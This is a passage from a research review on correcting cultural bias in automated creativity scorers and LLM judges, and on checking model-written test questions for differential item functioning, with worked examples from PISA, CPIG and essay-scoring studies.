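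There is even less evidence on culture. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review from September 2026, finds current creativity scorers promising for reliability and validity in particular languages but calls cultural fairness "a significant challenge". Multilingual studies mostly report a correlation for each language. They already have the data to calculate an SMD for each one, but because each language had its own raters, the SMD would show only whether the machine's scores match those of each panel.

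## Correcting a scorer that fails for a group

When a group-by-group comparison finds a gap, the right remedy depends on the kind of gap. If a group's scores are all half a point too low, adding half a point to each corrects them. If the scorer ranks a group's stories in the wrong order, it needs to be retrained. If two groups of raters disagree, someone has to decide whose ratings the scorer should follow.

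| Fault | Remedy to try | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are too high, too low or too bunched | Recalibration | Local ratings of a sample of responses |
| The scorer ranks responses differently from local raters | Fine-tuning | Local ratings, usually more of them |
| Groups of raters disagree with one another | A model that predicts each rater or group separately | Ratings that record who gave them |
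| An LLM judge applies another audience's standard | Naming the audience in the prompt | Local ratings to check the result |

### Recalibration

Recalibration leaves the scorer as it is and converts its scores afterwards. The simplest conversion is a straight line:

corrected score = *a* + *b* × score

Here *a* moves all the scores up or down, and *b* spreads them out or squeezes them together. The builder collects local ratings of a sample and chooses the *a* and *b* that bring the scores closest to those ratings. In this invented example, two scorers are both one point too low on average, so the builder adds 1 to every score from both.

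| Story | Local raters | Scorer 1 | Scorer 1 plus 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 2 plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

After the correction, Scorer 1 matches the local raters exactly. Scorer 2 has the right average but still places P above Q, as it would after any conversion that keeps scores in the same order. Its correlation with the local raters is still 0.5.

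Stretching the scores can undo bunching, but it also magnifies the scorer's random errors, and it can't separate responses that received the same score. Such ties are a problem with LLM judges, which often use only a few values. When Saretzki and colleagues asked GPT-4 for scores between 10 and 50, it mostly gave 10, 15, 20, 30, 35 or 50.

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) tested how much recalibration can help. They had 18 open language models score 1,000 essays by American pupils from 1 to 6. Of the models' scores, 97% were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of human raters' scores. The researchers then used small samples of human-scored essays to learn where each score level should begin, and measured agreement (QWK) on the remaining essays.

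| What the correction used, with 100 human-scored essays | QWK |
|---|---|
| The best model's score | 0.54 |
| The average of the three best models | 0.62 |
| Essay length alone | 0.69 |
| The three best models and essay length | 0.76 |

The best model had reached 0.60 with no correction, so recalibrating a single model did not help, even with 400 essays. The combination with length matched the agreement between two human raters (0.745), and it reached 0.72 with only 25 human-scored essays. It also worked fairly well on new essay questions, averaging 0.74.

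The combination works because the human raters gave longer essays much higher scores and the models did so only weakly. In one run, the fitted formula was

*s* = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average model score) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

Doubling an essay's length therefore adds 1.39 × ln 2 = 0.96 points even if the models' quality ratings stay the same. Pupils could raise their scores by padding, and any group that tends to write concisely would score lower. Before using the method for stories, a builder should check that length predicts local ratings equally well in every group.

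A single formula for everyone also can't close a gap between groups whose work the scorer treats differently. In the earlier invented example, the machine scored group B 0.20 points too low, and adding 0.20 to group B's scores alone would correct that group's average. This correction is only as precise as the estimate of the gap, so it needs as many rated responses as that estimate does. It also carries over the local raters' severity, so an unusually harsh panel would make the corrected scores too low.

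### One calibrated judge or two averaged judges

The clearest cross-cultural test of recalibration is in art criticism. In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 15 models critique artworks from six traditions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each critique from 1 to 5, using an expert's critique of the same work as a guide. For 13 of the 15 models, critiques of Western art scored higher than critiques of Chinese art, and the average gap was 0.39 points.

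The models may write worse critiques of Chinese art, or the judge may undervalue good ones. To rule out the second explanation, the researchers removed the culture label from the judge's prompt for 50 critiques, and the gap grew from 0.54 to 0.61 points. But the judge could still infer the tradition from the critique and the expert's text, so this is weak evidence that the judge was fair. A better test would be to compare the judge's scores with human scores separately for each tradition.

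Before choosing Claude Opus 4.5, the researchers tried eight judges, whose average scores ranged from 3.42 to 4.52, and also tried pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 had an ICC of −0.50 on 150 critiques, which the researchers attributed to incompatible scales. Different scales can't fully explain this, because they bring an ICC towards zero but not below it. A negative ICC means that critiques one judge scored higher tended to get lower scores from the other, so averaging the two would cancel out much of what each had measured.

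Yu and colleagues therefore kept one judge and fitted an S-shaped curve to human ratings of 295 critiques:

corrected score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(*a* × score + *b*)))

On another 155 critiques, the judge's average error fell from 0.454 to 0.446 points, or 1.7%. Its rank correlation with the human scores stayed at 0.45, as expected, because a curve that always rises keeps the scores in the same order. More ratings would probably not have helped much, since the error was already 0.447 with 200 ratings. The same curve was used for all six traditions, and it increased the error by about 6% for Islamic and Indian art.

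The researchers conclude that calibrating one judge is more reliable than averaging two. That is plausible for two judges that rank critiques in opposite orders, but they don't report how far the averaged scores were from human ones. Averaging can help, as it did with Rangel and Davalos's three best models. A builder should check that judges' scores rise and fall together before averaging them.

### Fine-tuning on local ratings

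Fine-tuning trains a model further on local responses and ratings. Because this changes the model itself, it can repair a fault like Scorer 2's. If local raters care more about fit than novelty, the model can learn to rank an apt idea above a strange one.

A small number of ratings can be enough. In *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 32 scored essays, had it score unrated essays, and trained it further on the scores it was most certain about. They then spread out the final scores to correct for bunching. The model reached 91.2% of the performance it usually reaches with about 1,000 scored essays.

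Both additions have side effects. If the model already undervalues a dialect, training it on its own scores may reinforce that bias. The stretching formula depends on the highest and lowest scores in the batch, so one outlier can change every other essay's score. The experiments tested essay scoring in general, so they don't show that 32 ratings are enough to teach a model another culture's standards.

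Gayed trained his TOEFL scorer on 480 essays answering two questions. Rangel and Davalos report its agreement with human raters as 0.70, which just meets the usual minimum. But it still gave German writers higher scores than Japanese writers whom human raters had placed in the same score band. Fine-tuning on a mixed sample can therefore make a scorer accurate overall without removing a gap between groups, so a builder has to compare the groups again afterwards.

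Other experiments used very different amounts of data. Luchini and colleagues' story scorer learned each of eleven panels' standards from fewer than 150 stories per language, though training on stories in one language may have helped it score stories in another. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring two reward models' values close together. None of these experiments measured how many local ratings are needed to replace a ranking learned from another country's raters. A builder can estimate this by training on 50, 100, 200 and 400 local responses and testing each version on a separate local sample.

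*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) warns that a fine-tuned model may do worse when the population changes, and advises against tuning it closely to people who won't be relevant later. For example, a scorer tuned on this year's student volunteers could be a poor choice for next year's job applicants.

### Predicting each rater, then combining

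A model fine-tuned on a mixed rater pool mostly learns the largest group's preferences. *PAFO* (2026) describes a direct remedy, which is to train a reward model on everyone's choices and then continue training a separate copy on each minority group's choices.

Individuals may matter more than groups. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each person in a rater pool would score a new text. Their data were 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The model received the comment, the rater's identity and the rater's groups, such as gender and ethnicity. Training reduced this quantity:

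error = average of (predicted rating by this rater − actual rating by this rater)²

The user then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws many juries with that makeup, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages as the score.

A standard model that gave everyone the same score differed from individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. The error fell to 0.81 when the model was given only the raters' groups, and to 0.61 when it used their individual identities. Most of the improvement therefore came from accounting for differences between people in the same group. Black raters saw the largest gain, with their error falling from 1.12 to 0.65. When moderators of online communities chose their own juries, 14% of the decisions changed.

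Applied to creativity, this method would make the choice between standards explicit. In the earlier invented example, group 1 gives story A 4.4 and story B 3.4, while group 2 gives them 3.2 and 4.2. A jury of nine people from group 1 and three from group 2 would give the stories 4.1 and 3.6, and an even jury would give both 3.8. Changing the jury takes seconds and requires no new ratings, but the method can't represent people who are missing from the rater pool. It doesn't need many ratings from each person, since most of the raters had scored only 20 comments, but it needs a record of the personal characteristics used to choose the jury.

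Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid collecting personal data. They train several reward models and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The aim is for the weighted share of models that prefer one response to match the share of people who do:

error = average of (share of models preferring A − share of raters preferring A)²

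If 60% of raters prefer A to B, a single reward model can only rank A above or below B. If it picks A, its error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. A pair of models, one picking A with weight 0.6 and the other picking B with weight 0.4, has no error. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of models can come close to matching everyone's choices, and in their experiments the sets did better than the best possible single model.

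Without personal data, though, nobody can tell whose taste each model represents, because many different populations could produce the same 60%. The method suits a builder who wants to show how divided people are about a story, but it can't produce a score that represents Korean readers.

Work from 2026 tries to combine the two approaches. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's preferences into a part shared by the whole population and a personal part, so researchers can study each separately. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether a model can infer a new person's preferences from a few examples, which could help with raters outside the original pool. None of these experiments used creativity ratings.

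### Telling a judge which culture to judge for

The easiest fix to try with an LLM judge is adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "judge this as a reader in Nigeria would". This could bring the judge's scores closer to those of Nigerian readers, or it could make the scores reflect a stereotype of those readers.

*CuBEs* tested AI judges against local opinion in 12 countries, including Nigeria, Pakistan, France and Australia. Five people in each country read 31 short conversations set in their own culture and decided whether a chatbot had behaved badly. In one, the chatbot helped a user keep a log related to *usog*, a Filipino folk illness, and raters decided whether the chatbot was encouraging a delusion. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had a weighted kappa of 0.63 with the local majorities.

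The judges understated the differences between countries. A judge that relied on national stereotypes would be more likely to exaggerate them, so this result shows little sign of stereotyping. However, the same judge wasn't tested both with and without the cultural context, so the experiment can't show whether the context helped.

The differences between countries are also uncertain. Each country's raters saw their own versions of the conversations, so a stricter verdict in Pakistan could reflect differences in the text rather than in the raters. Raters often disagreed even within a country. Average agreement between two raters was 0.54 in Nigeria but only 0.10 in France, so the majority verdict of five French raters could easily change with a different five.

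Lee and colleagues varied the prompt by telling judges to answer as someone from a particular culture. When the persona matched the culture shown in an image, the judges' scores differed from those of that culture's panel by 0.81 points on average, compared with 1.09 when the persona came from the other culture. The matching persona therefore worked better than the wrong one, but this comparison doesn't establish that a persona is better than none. In 5 of 12 cases, a judge came closest to the matching panel without a persona.

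A persona is more useful when the audience and the work come from different cultures. On a scale where −1 is the Chinese panel's view and +1 is the American panel's, the judges' scores for Chinese images averaged −0.35 over all the prompts and −0.20 with an American persona. The persona moved the scores slightly toward the American panel's view, and a longer description of it made almost no difference.

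Adding examples of local ratings made the scores worse. Lee and colleagues showed the judges five rated images, one for each score from 1 to 5, and the judges' scores for Chinese images moved further from the American panel's, even when Americans had supplied the example ratings. Modarres and colleagues found that rated examples left scores for Persian texts largely unchanged and sometimes lowered agreement with people. Examples have worked better for essays, according to research that Rangel and Davalos cite, perhaps because essay raters follow a written scoring guide.

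None of these tests would catch a judge that stereotypes by rewarding token cultural details. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that their judges gave too much credit for superficial changes to Indian maths problems, such as a swapped name. A judge told to score stories for Indian readers might likewise reward any mention of Diwali. A builder could test for this by adding such details to a weak story and checking whether the judge raises its score more than local readers do.

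### One standard or several

Group-specific models and prompts allow a different standard for each group, but people disagree about whether to use separate standards. The case for them is that readers in a country are the best judges of what seems creative there. A single average overrides smaller groups' judgments and can produce scores that nobody agrees with, such as the tie between stories A and B.

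One objection is that scores become harder to compare, since a 4 from Polish raters and a 4 from Egyptian raters can mean different things. A single standard doesn't fully solve this problem. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* describes a comparison of American and Chinese students in which idea counts were comparable between the countries, but originality scores were only partly comparable.

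Another objection is that someone has to assign people to groups, which is difficult for those with ties to two countries. Halpern and colleagues add that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, which fits the small gain from group labels in jury learning. Smaller groups describe people more precisely but soon have too little data. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) deals with this by letting groups overlap, so a person's answers can count towards several broad groups instead of one narrow one.

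*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) models each reader's judgements of stories and then groups readers by taste, which avoids assuming that people from one country like the same things. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) uses named groups to check how well a system serves each one compared with the best result that group could have had.

Much of the dispute disappears if the standard depends on the audience rather than the writer. A publisher can then judge every submission by the same standard, and no writer has to declare a nationality. A researcher comparing Poland and Egypt can score all the stories by both countries' standards. If the Polish stories score higher on both, the result doesn't depend on the choice of standard, and if the order reverses, the researcher should report that. Lee and colleagues similarly recommend publishing judges' agreement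 with each panel separately.

Adding points to group B's scores corrects the scorer's error relative to one panel's standard, but it still treats people differently by group, which may be unacceptable or illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores by race, religion, sex or national origin. Retraining the scorer until the gap closes avoids this, because the final scorer doesn't need group membership as an input.

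### When to keep human raters

Human scoring is often cheaper for a small group. A builder might need 100 rated responses to correct a scorer and another 200 to test it. If the group will produce only 300 responses, people will have scored all of them by the time the scorer is tested. The final round of ratings for *CuBEs* cost $3,022.50, or about $1.60 per judgement, and two pilot rounds added $2,362.50. Those raters had to read conversations, so short creative ideas should cost less to rate.

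People are also better than models at finding exceptional work. In Rangel and Davalos's experiment, human raters gave 72 essays a 5 or 6, and a typical model gave the same score to only 3% of them. Recalibration can't reliably identify the rest if the model gave both them and many ordinary essays a 4. The organisers of a writing prize could use a scorer to remove blank or irrelevant entries, but they should have people read the others.

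Automated scores are least dependable when responses differ only in matters of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese creative texts, matched for correctness and length. Standard reward models picked the text that people preferred 52.7% of the time and LLM judges 53.9%, hardly better than guessing. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first reached 81.8%, and newer LLM judges may also do better than those tested. Anyone who wants to replace human raters should run this kind of test with local readers and equally competent responses.

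## Writing and checking test questions with a language model

Even with fair scoring, a test is unfair if its questions suit some people's experience better than others'. For example, a creative problem about a farmers' market is easier for a pupil who has been to one. Test builders faced this problem long before language models existed, but a model can write hundreds of questions in an afternoon, more than a panel from each country is likely to read closely.

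The Creative Psychometric Item Generator (CPIG), which Laverghetta and colleagues described in 2024, writes short scenarios for tests of creative problem solving and tries to improve them over five rounds. Language models do the writing, answering and scoring.

### How CPIG works

Before the first round, GPT-3.5 produced 50 word lists, each with three names, a place and an action. One list contained Mark, Amy, Lucas, "beach" and "swimming". In every round, a language model was prompted to write one scenario from each list, following guidelines and examples from experts. The lists gave the model specific details to start from and made every prompt different.

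A program then rejected scenarios that were very short or hard to read, and any with phrases such as "must decide" or "on the one hand", which often introduce a ready-made choice of solutions. The model had up to ten attempts at each list.

Next, language models answered each surviving scenario 10 to 20 times. Models tend to suggest similar solutions to the same problem, so the researchers gave some of them invented profiles. A profile might describe a Hispanic woman who works in real estate, or consist of questionnaire statements about traits linked to creativity, such as openness to experience. The profiles made the answers' originality scores vary more, though still less than the scores of people's answers.

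A scoring model then rated the originality of every answer, and each scenario's score was the average rating of its answers. Four scenarios became examples in the prompt for the next round. One version of the system used the four with the highest scores. Another chose four that scored well but differed from one another, because the top scenarios could be almost identical. A third picked four at random, for comparison.

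The researchers show two scenarios that one model wrote from the same word list. In the first round, Noah is a gardener whose customer Lily keeps asking him for extra work, and it isn't clear what problem he has to solve. By the fifth round, Noah and Lily are married, and a new family in their small town is stealing plants from the community garden and selling them at the farmers' market. The teacher who might help is a close friend of that family.

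Answers became more original whichever model wrote the scenarios, and some models' average scores more than doubled. But the same scoring model chose the examples and measured the improvement, so part of the gain may only show that the scenarios came to suit that model. Its scores match human ratings only loosely on new questions.

A high average also doesn't show that a question can tell people apart. Suppose the answers to one scenario all score 4, while the answers to another range from 2 to 5 and average 3.5. CPIG would rank the first scenario higher, although the second is more useful for finding out who is creative.

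People reviewed the scenarios, but no human test takers answered them. Five experienced raters and two of the researchers judged the scenarios' complexity and difficulty. More of the fifth-round scenarios had the right complexity, but difficulty hardly changed. The raters' averaged scores had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of only about 0.5. Neither scale covered whether people in another country would find the situation familiar. Laverghetta and colleagues advise against using the scenarios until they have had a more thorough review.

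A trial with real students is feasible. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, a language model also criticised and revised its questions over several cycles, but researchers then gave them to nearly 1,700 students in 91 college classes. All the colleges were in the United States, so a similar trial of CPIG would still need people from other countries.

### Where culture enters

Culture can affect a CPIG question at every stage.

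| Stage | Where the material came from | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing scenarios | Names, places and actions from GPT-3.5, with examples from experts | The model's usual settings become the test's settings |
| Answering them | Models with invented profiles, some using names from New York and US Census records | A scenario seems to work for everyone because no one from elsewhere has tried it |
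| Scoring the answers | A model trained on Western raters' judgements | Answers that other raters would admire get low scores |
| Choosing examples | The same scorer, in every round | A small preference grows |

The researchers named the simulated respondents using the most common first names in New York's 2016 register of baby names and the most common surnames in the US Census for each demographic group. They did not use these records to name the characters in the scenarios. A model given a name common among Hispanic families in New York is a poor substitute for a test taker in Bogotá. It may also be a poor substitute for a New Yorker, since prompts that describe a person often change a model's judgements only slightly.

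Repeated selection could turn a mild preference into a strong one. Suppose a fifth of the first-round scenarios are about duties to relatives, the rest are about the office, and the scorer's preference lowers the family scenarios' scores by 0.6 standard deviations. Family scenarios would then fill about 7% of the top places instead of 20%. The chance that all four examples are about the office, leaving the model no family scenarios to imitate in the next round, would rise from about two in five to about three in four. The word lists would limit this drift, because every new scenario must still include its own names, place and action.

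Laverghetta and colleagues warned of cultural bias but didn't measure it. They could start by counting the kinds of family, workplace and institution in the first and fifth rounds of their existing scenarios. If the variety fell between those rounds when the scorer chose the examples, but not when the program chose them at random, the scorer would be the likely cause.

### Cultural content in model-written material

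Other researchers have since made counts of this kind, mostly outside creativity testing. Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, gave 60 English maths problems to Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model to act as a teacher in India, Pakistan or Italy and adapt the problems for pupils there, in seven languages altogether. They then recorded what the models did with the names, foods, places and other details, 6,489 cases in all.

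Some of the adaptations were wrong. In Urdu and Sindhi versions, an Easter egg hunt became an egg-finding competition at Eid, which is not an Eid tradition. In Bengali problems for pupils in India, 76% of the references to money used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh. The models usually changed names and currencies but kept "third-graders", although Indian pupils would say "Standard 3" and Pakistani pupils "Class 3".

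A reviewer could spot any of these mistakes by reading the problem. A loss of variety is harder to notice, because each problem can look fine alone. Suchdev and Lovato measured variety with Shannon entropy, in bits:

variety = −(sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over all the different values)

Here *p* is the share of cases in which a value appears. Eight equally common names have a variety of 3 bits, and two have 1 bit. Average variety fell in all 21 combinations of language and model. Personal names lost by far the most, 2.64 bits on average, which is like going from 30 equally common names to about five.

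Losses in most other categories were small, and some may be harmless. If an English problem uses both "dollars" and a dollar sign, and the Urdu version uses "rupees" for both, the measured variety falls even though the translation is correct. The models also adapted each problem in a separate prompt, with no record of the names already used. A test builder can avoid repeated names by supplying a different one each time, as CPIG's word lists do. The grade levels and the egg hunt are harder to fix, because someone has to know what to look for. Neither of the two people who coded the changes knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, and they recorded what changed without judging whether it was suitable, so the study doesn't show how often the adaptations were wrong.

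*TALES* (2025) asked 108 annotators from 71 regions of India to find cultural errors in stories, rather than test questions, written by six language models. The annotators found misrepresentations in all the models' work, especially in stories written in Indian languages or set in lesser-known regions. Errors about food, social practices and social norms were frequent. When the researchers turned the errors into quiz questions, the models answered them surprisingly well. A model can therefore answer questions about a custom correctly and still misrepresent it in a story, so passing a quiz about the culture isn't enough for a builder to approve a model for writing questions.

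Test developers also check for content that is accurate but relevant to only some of the people taking the test. Stowe, Longwill and colleagues, in *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content*, looked for such content in material generated for a large English proficiency test. A realistic scenario about a college fraternity, for example, could still make a bad question for an international test.

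### Measuring whether a question favours a group

Reviewers can flag a question that looks unfair, but checking whether it gives one group an advantage requires test takers' answers. The usual approach is to compare people of equal ability, since even on a fair question one group may score lower on average because it is less creative or less practised at this kind of task. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able people from two groups have different expected scores on it.

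Researchers estimate ability from people's answers to the whole test, then fit a curve for each group that gives the expected score on the question at every level of ability. In this invented example, ratings run from 1 to 5:

| Ability | Expected score, group A | Expected score, group B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| High | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.09 |

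The index NCDIF (non-compensatory DIF) averages the squared gap over the people in one of the groups:

NCDIF = average of (expected score in group B − expected score in group A at the same ability)²

If a third of group B is at each level, the NCDIF is 0.14 / 3 = 0.047. Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out. If a question favoured group A by 0.2 points among weaker test-takers and group B by 0.2 points among stronger ones, the average gap could be zero, but the NCDIF would be 0.04. NCDIF doesn't show which group a question favours, so researchers also report the signed area between the two curves, which is negative when the question is harder for the comparison group than for the reference group.

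DIF analysis depends on measuring ability fairly, but researchers can measure ability only with the test itself. *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty* (Lyu, Wang and Xu, 2025) describes an extreme case in which group A scores lower than group B on every question. Group A may be less able, or the groups may be equally able and every question may favour group B. The answers fit both explanations equally well. Researchers get around this by assuming that most questions are fair and using those, called anchors, to put the groups on one scale. DIF analysis can therefore find questions that behave differently from the rest of a test, but it can't detect a bias that affects the whole test. This limit is important for CPIG because its questions would all have come through the same scorer.

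### DIF in model-written questions

Lyu and colleagues also provide one of the few cultural DIF results for questions written with AI. They analysed 234 questions from an adaptive English test in which people fill in the missing letters of words. They divided the 3,734 test takers into 12 groups, one for men and one for women in each of six native languages. They found DIF in 27 questions, most often in comparisons involving Mandarin speakers. Between Mandarin-speaking women and men, 21 questions showed DIF, so grouping people only by language would have hidden much of it.

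Those 27 questions are 12% of the total, while the same method flagged all 19 questions in a set from the PISA science test across ten countries and economies. This doesn't mean that the AI-assisted questions were fairer, because smaller gaps were easier to find in PISA, which had about 630 students per country or economy. Each language question needed only 500 answers to be included, or about 42 per group if spread evenly. A fair comparison would need the same groups to answer questions by people and by models in the same test.

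*Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation* (Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues, 2025) used that design. The researchers gave 1,201 Polish fourth-graders 96 maths and science questions written by GPT-4o and 96 from TIMSS, an international school test. The analysis flagged four science questions for gender DIF, two from each source. The three that were harder for girls were all about what conducts electricity, and the one that was harder for boys was about staying healthy. This suggests that a topic can cause DIF whether a person or a model writes the question. GPT-4o wrote about some topics very often, so a test it writes could include many questions on a topic that causes DIF. The trial did not measure cultural DIF, because all the pupils were Polish and the schools left out non-native speakers.

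It did reveal other faults that a cultural review would miss. Of GPT-4o's 48 science questions, 13 were too difficult, compared with none of the TIMSS questions. About a tenth of all the questions GPT-4o wrote were near-duplicates. The researchers deliberately did little editing, so a team that edits carefully should get better results.

Ouazzani (2026), in *Psychometric comparison of AI-assisted and traditional assessment item development*, studied a professional exam taken worldwide. AI-assisted questions were easier than traditional ones, even after accounting for the test taker's region. This result is useful for setting the exam's difficulty, but it doesn't show whether any question has DIF, because a set of questions can be easier overall and still contain some that are harder for people in one region than for equally able people elsewhere.

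None of these projects tested creativity questions. The best evidence on cultural DIF in creativity comes from a test whose questions were not written by language models.

### The PISA creative thinking test

*Cross-Cultural Differential Item Functioning in the PISA 2022 Creative Thinking Assessment* uses 137,851 students' answers to 30 questions. The students came from 63 countries and economies, which the researchers sorted into ten cultural clusters. They compared nine of the clusters with the tenth, the "Anglo" cluster of Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Students wrote or drew their answers, and coders scored them as 0 or 1, or as 0, 1 or 2.

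With so many students, even trivial gaps would be statistically significant, so the researchers flagged a question only if its NCDIF was above 0.0115, equivalent to a constant gap of about 0.11 points. They flagged 25 of the 30 questions, but 15 of those exceeded the cut-off in only one or two clusters. Research they cite found DIF in about the same share of questions in PISA's 2009 reading test, but none of those effects were large, while a few in the creative thinking test were. The worst question had an NCDIF of 0.188 in one cluster, equivalent to a gap of 0.43 points on a question worth at most two.

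Here are the results for six of the nine clusters:

| Cluster | Questions flagged | Flagged questions that were harder for the cluster | Average signed area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic Europe | 8 | 8 | −0.82 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (Jamaica only) | 16 | 11 | −0.69 |
| Latin America | 13 | 10 | −0.69 |
| Middle East | 14 | 7 | −0.21 |
| Confucian Asia | 14 | 3 | +0.34 |
| Nordic Europe | 4 | 1 | +0.48 |

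The exact counts may be unreliable. They add up to 98 across the nine clusters, but the study's separate table of questions contains only 79 flagged combinations of question and cluster.

Students in Confucian Asia had a net advantage on the region's flagged questions over Anglo students of the same estimated ability, which would be unexpected if the test simply rewarded a Western idea of creativity. Students in Germanic Europe (Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands) were at a disadvantage on every one of their region's flagged questions. Translation may be part of the reason, because the questions were first written and tried out in English. The advantage for Confucian Asia is on the flagged questions relative to the rest of the test, so it doesn't show that the test as a whole overestimates students in Korea or Singapore. The sample didn't include Japan or mainland China outside Hong Kong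 and Macao.

The worst PISA question was flagged in seven of the nine comparisons. All nine used the same Anglo reference, so the simplest explanation may be that the question is unusually easy for Anglo students rather than unusually hard for seven different cultures. Comparing every cluster with every other would help to settle this, but the study covers only nine of the 45 possible pairs. The choice of reference group can hide DIF. When Lyu and colleagues reanalysed the language test with an older method that needs a reference group, it mostly missed the DIF affecting two groups when either was the reference. The OECD hasn't released the PISA question, so outside researchers can't examine its wording.

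### The library question

The OECD has released another of the most strongly flagged questions. It shows a picture of a large library with several floors and a spiral staircase. Students imagine that they are on a local committee and suggest three different ways to make the library more accessible to wheelchair users. Three suitable and sufficiently different ideas earn full credit, two earn partial credit, and anything less earns none.

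The scoring guide counts ideas as different if they belong to different categories, such as changes to the building, help from people, and technology. Ideas in the same category can also count if they involve distinct tools, strategies or people. Consider two invented answers:

| | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Idea 1 | Build a ramp | Have staff meet wheelchair users at the door |
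| Idea 2 | Install a lift | Start a rota of volunteers to fetch books |
| Idea 3 | Offer books by online order | Pair each wheelchair user with another reader |

The first student's ideas are easy to tell apart because the guide has many subcategories for building work and technology. The second student's ideas all involve help from people. A coder who sees three different groups of helpers would give full credit, but one who sees a single idea, "get someone to help", would give none.

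This question disadvantaged Jamaican students more than any other question did. The researchers suggest that the students were unfamiliar with the grand library and were more likely to think of neighbours helping one another than of a committee with a building budget. The guide would then have made it harder for them to earn three separate credits.

That account is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers read the question and its guide, not the students' answers, so they don't know whether Jamaicans suggested more human help. The 906 Jamaican students made up the entire Sub-Saharan Africa cluster, because an existing classification of cultures puts Jamaica there. Part of the argument relies on research into public libraries and community values in Africa, which may not apply to Jamaica. The question was also flagged in four other clusters, which an explanation specific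 to Jamaica can't account for.

DIF statistics can't separate the effect of a question from that of its scoring guide, because they are calculated from scores that depend on both. Researchers could separate the two with an experiment in which half of the students see a picture of a small single-storey library instead. Coders would score all the answers twice, once with the current guide and once with a guide that distinguishes types of human help as finely as types of building work. If the gap shrank with the new picture, the setting was responsible, and if it shrank with the new guide, the scoring was. Researchers could test the new guide on the existing answers without recruiting more students.

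The same doubt applies to a question in which students wrote three titles for a comic about space. The guide treats "Climate Change" and "Global Warming" as the same idea but gives credit for a playful change of subject, such as "Cosmic Friends". Students in the Middle East did worse on this question than Anglo students of equal estimated ability. The researchers suspect that schools there teach students to find one exact, formal title. If so, adding "give titles with different subjects and tones" to the instructions might remove much of the gap.

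### A procedure for model-written questions

Duolingo (2024), the language-learning company, describes how it develops questions for its English test, a process others could adapt. A model writes the questions, people review them for quality and fairness, and the company then pilots them. Once the questions are live, the company analyses the answers for differential item functioning (DIF) and reviews the questions for fairness again. A creativity test with fewer test takers should run the DIF analysis on the pilot, since it may never collect enough answers later.

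**Test builders can start with varied material.** For a test in Poland, Kenya and Korea, people in each country can list names, places and ordinary problems to replace the lists from GPT-3.5. The expert examples in the prompt should also come from all three countries. Using several models helps a little, since the three in Suchdev and Lovato's study made the same replacement only a third of the time, but each had its own narrow range. If a scorer chooses examples for later rounds, the builder can take the highest-scoring scenarios from each country's material instead of the highest-scoring overall. In the earlier example, this would guarantee that the four include family scenarios.

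**People from each culture should review the questions.** Besides flagging offensive content, they should say whether the situation could happen where they live, what a sensible person there would do, and whether a test taker would need any special knowledge. They also need the scoring guide and sample answers, because the library question might have passed a review of its text alone. One reviewer per country may be too few, since the models in *TALES* did much worse with lesser-known regions.

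Software can help decide which questions to read first. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models to predict DIF between eight pairs of groups from a question's text, then identified the words behind each prediction. This method needs no new test takers, but the models learn from DIF in earlier questions, so they could easily miss a problem that those questions didn't have.

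**Trying the questions on people** can reveal problems that even good reviewers miss. One of the two GPT-4o questions flagged for gender in Poland came from a set that researchers had chosen for its high expert ratings. Simulated test takers can't replace real ones. In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, four language models answered a depression questionnaire as people of different backgrounds. Their answers showed DIF by gender, but in a different pattern from real people's answers. A test builder who relied on the simulated answers could remove fair questions and keep unfair ones.

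If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, about 250 people in each group must answer a question for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point gap between groups on it. Each person needs to answer only some of the questions. In the Polish trial, each pupil saw a quarter of the 192 questions, so about 300 pupils answered each one, and the sets overlapped so that the researchers could put all the questions on one scale. Some of the questions should be older ones that have already worked well in every group, because these make better anchors than questions that all came from the same model.

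**DIF analysis.** People should rate the trial answers, because if CPIG's own scorer rated them, a gap between groups could come from the scorer instead of the question. Each rater should score answers from every group. If there are several groups, comparing every pair is safer than choosing one country as the standard. The builder should also set a minimum gap size in advance, so that questions aren't all flagged just because the trial is large, or all cleared just because it is small.

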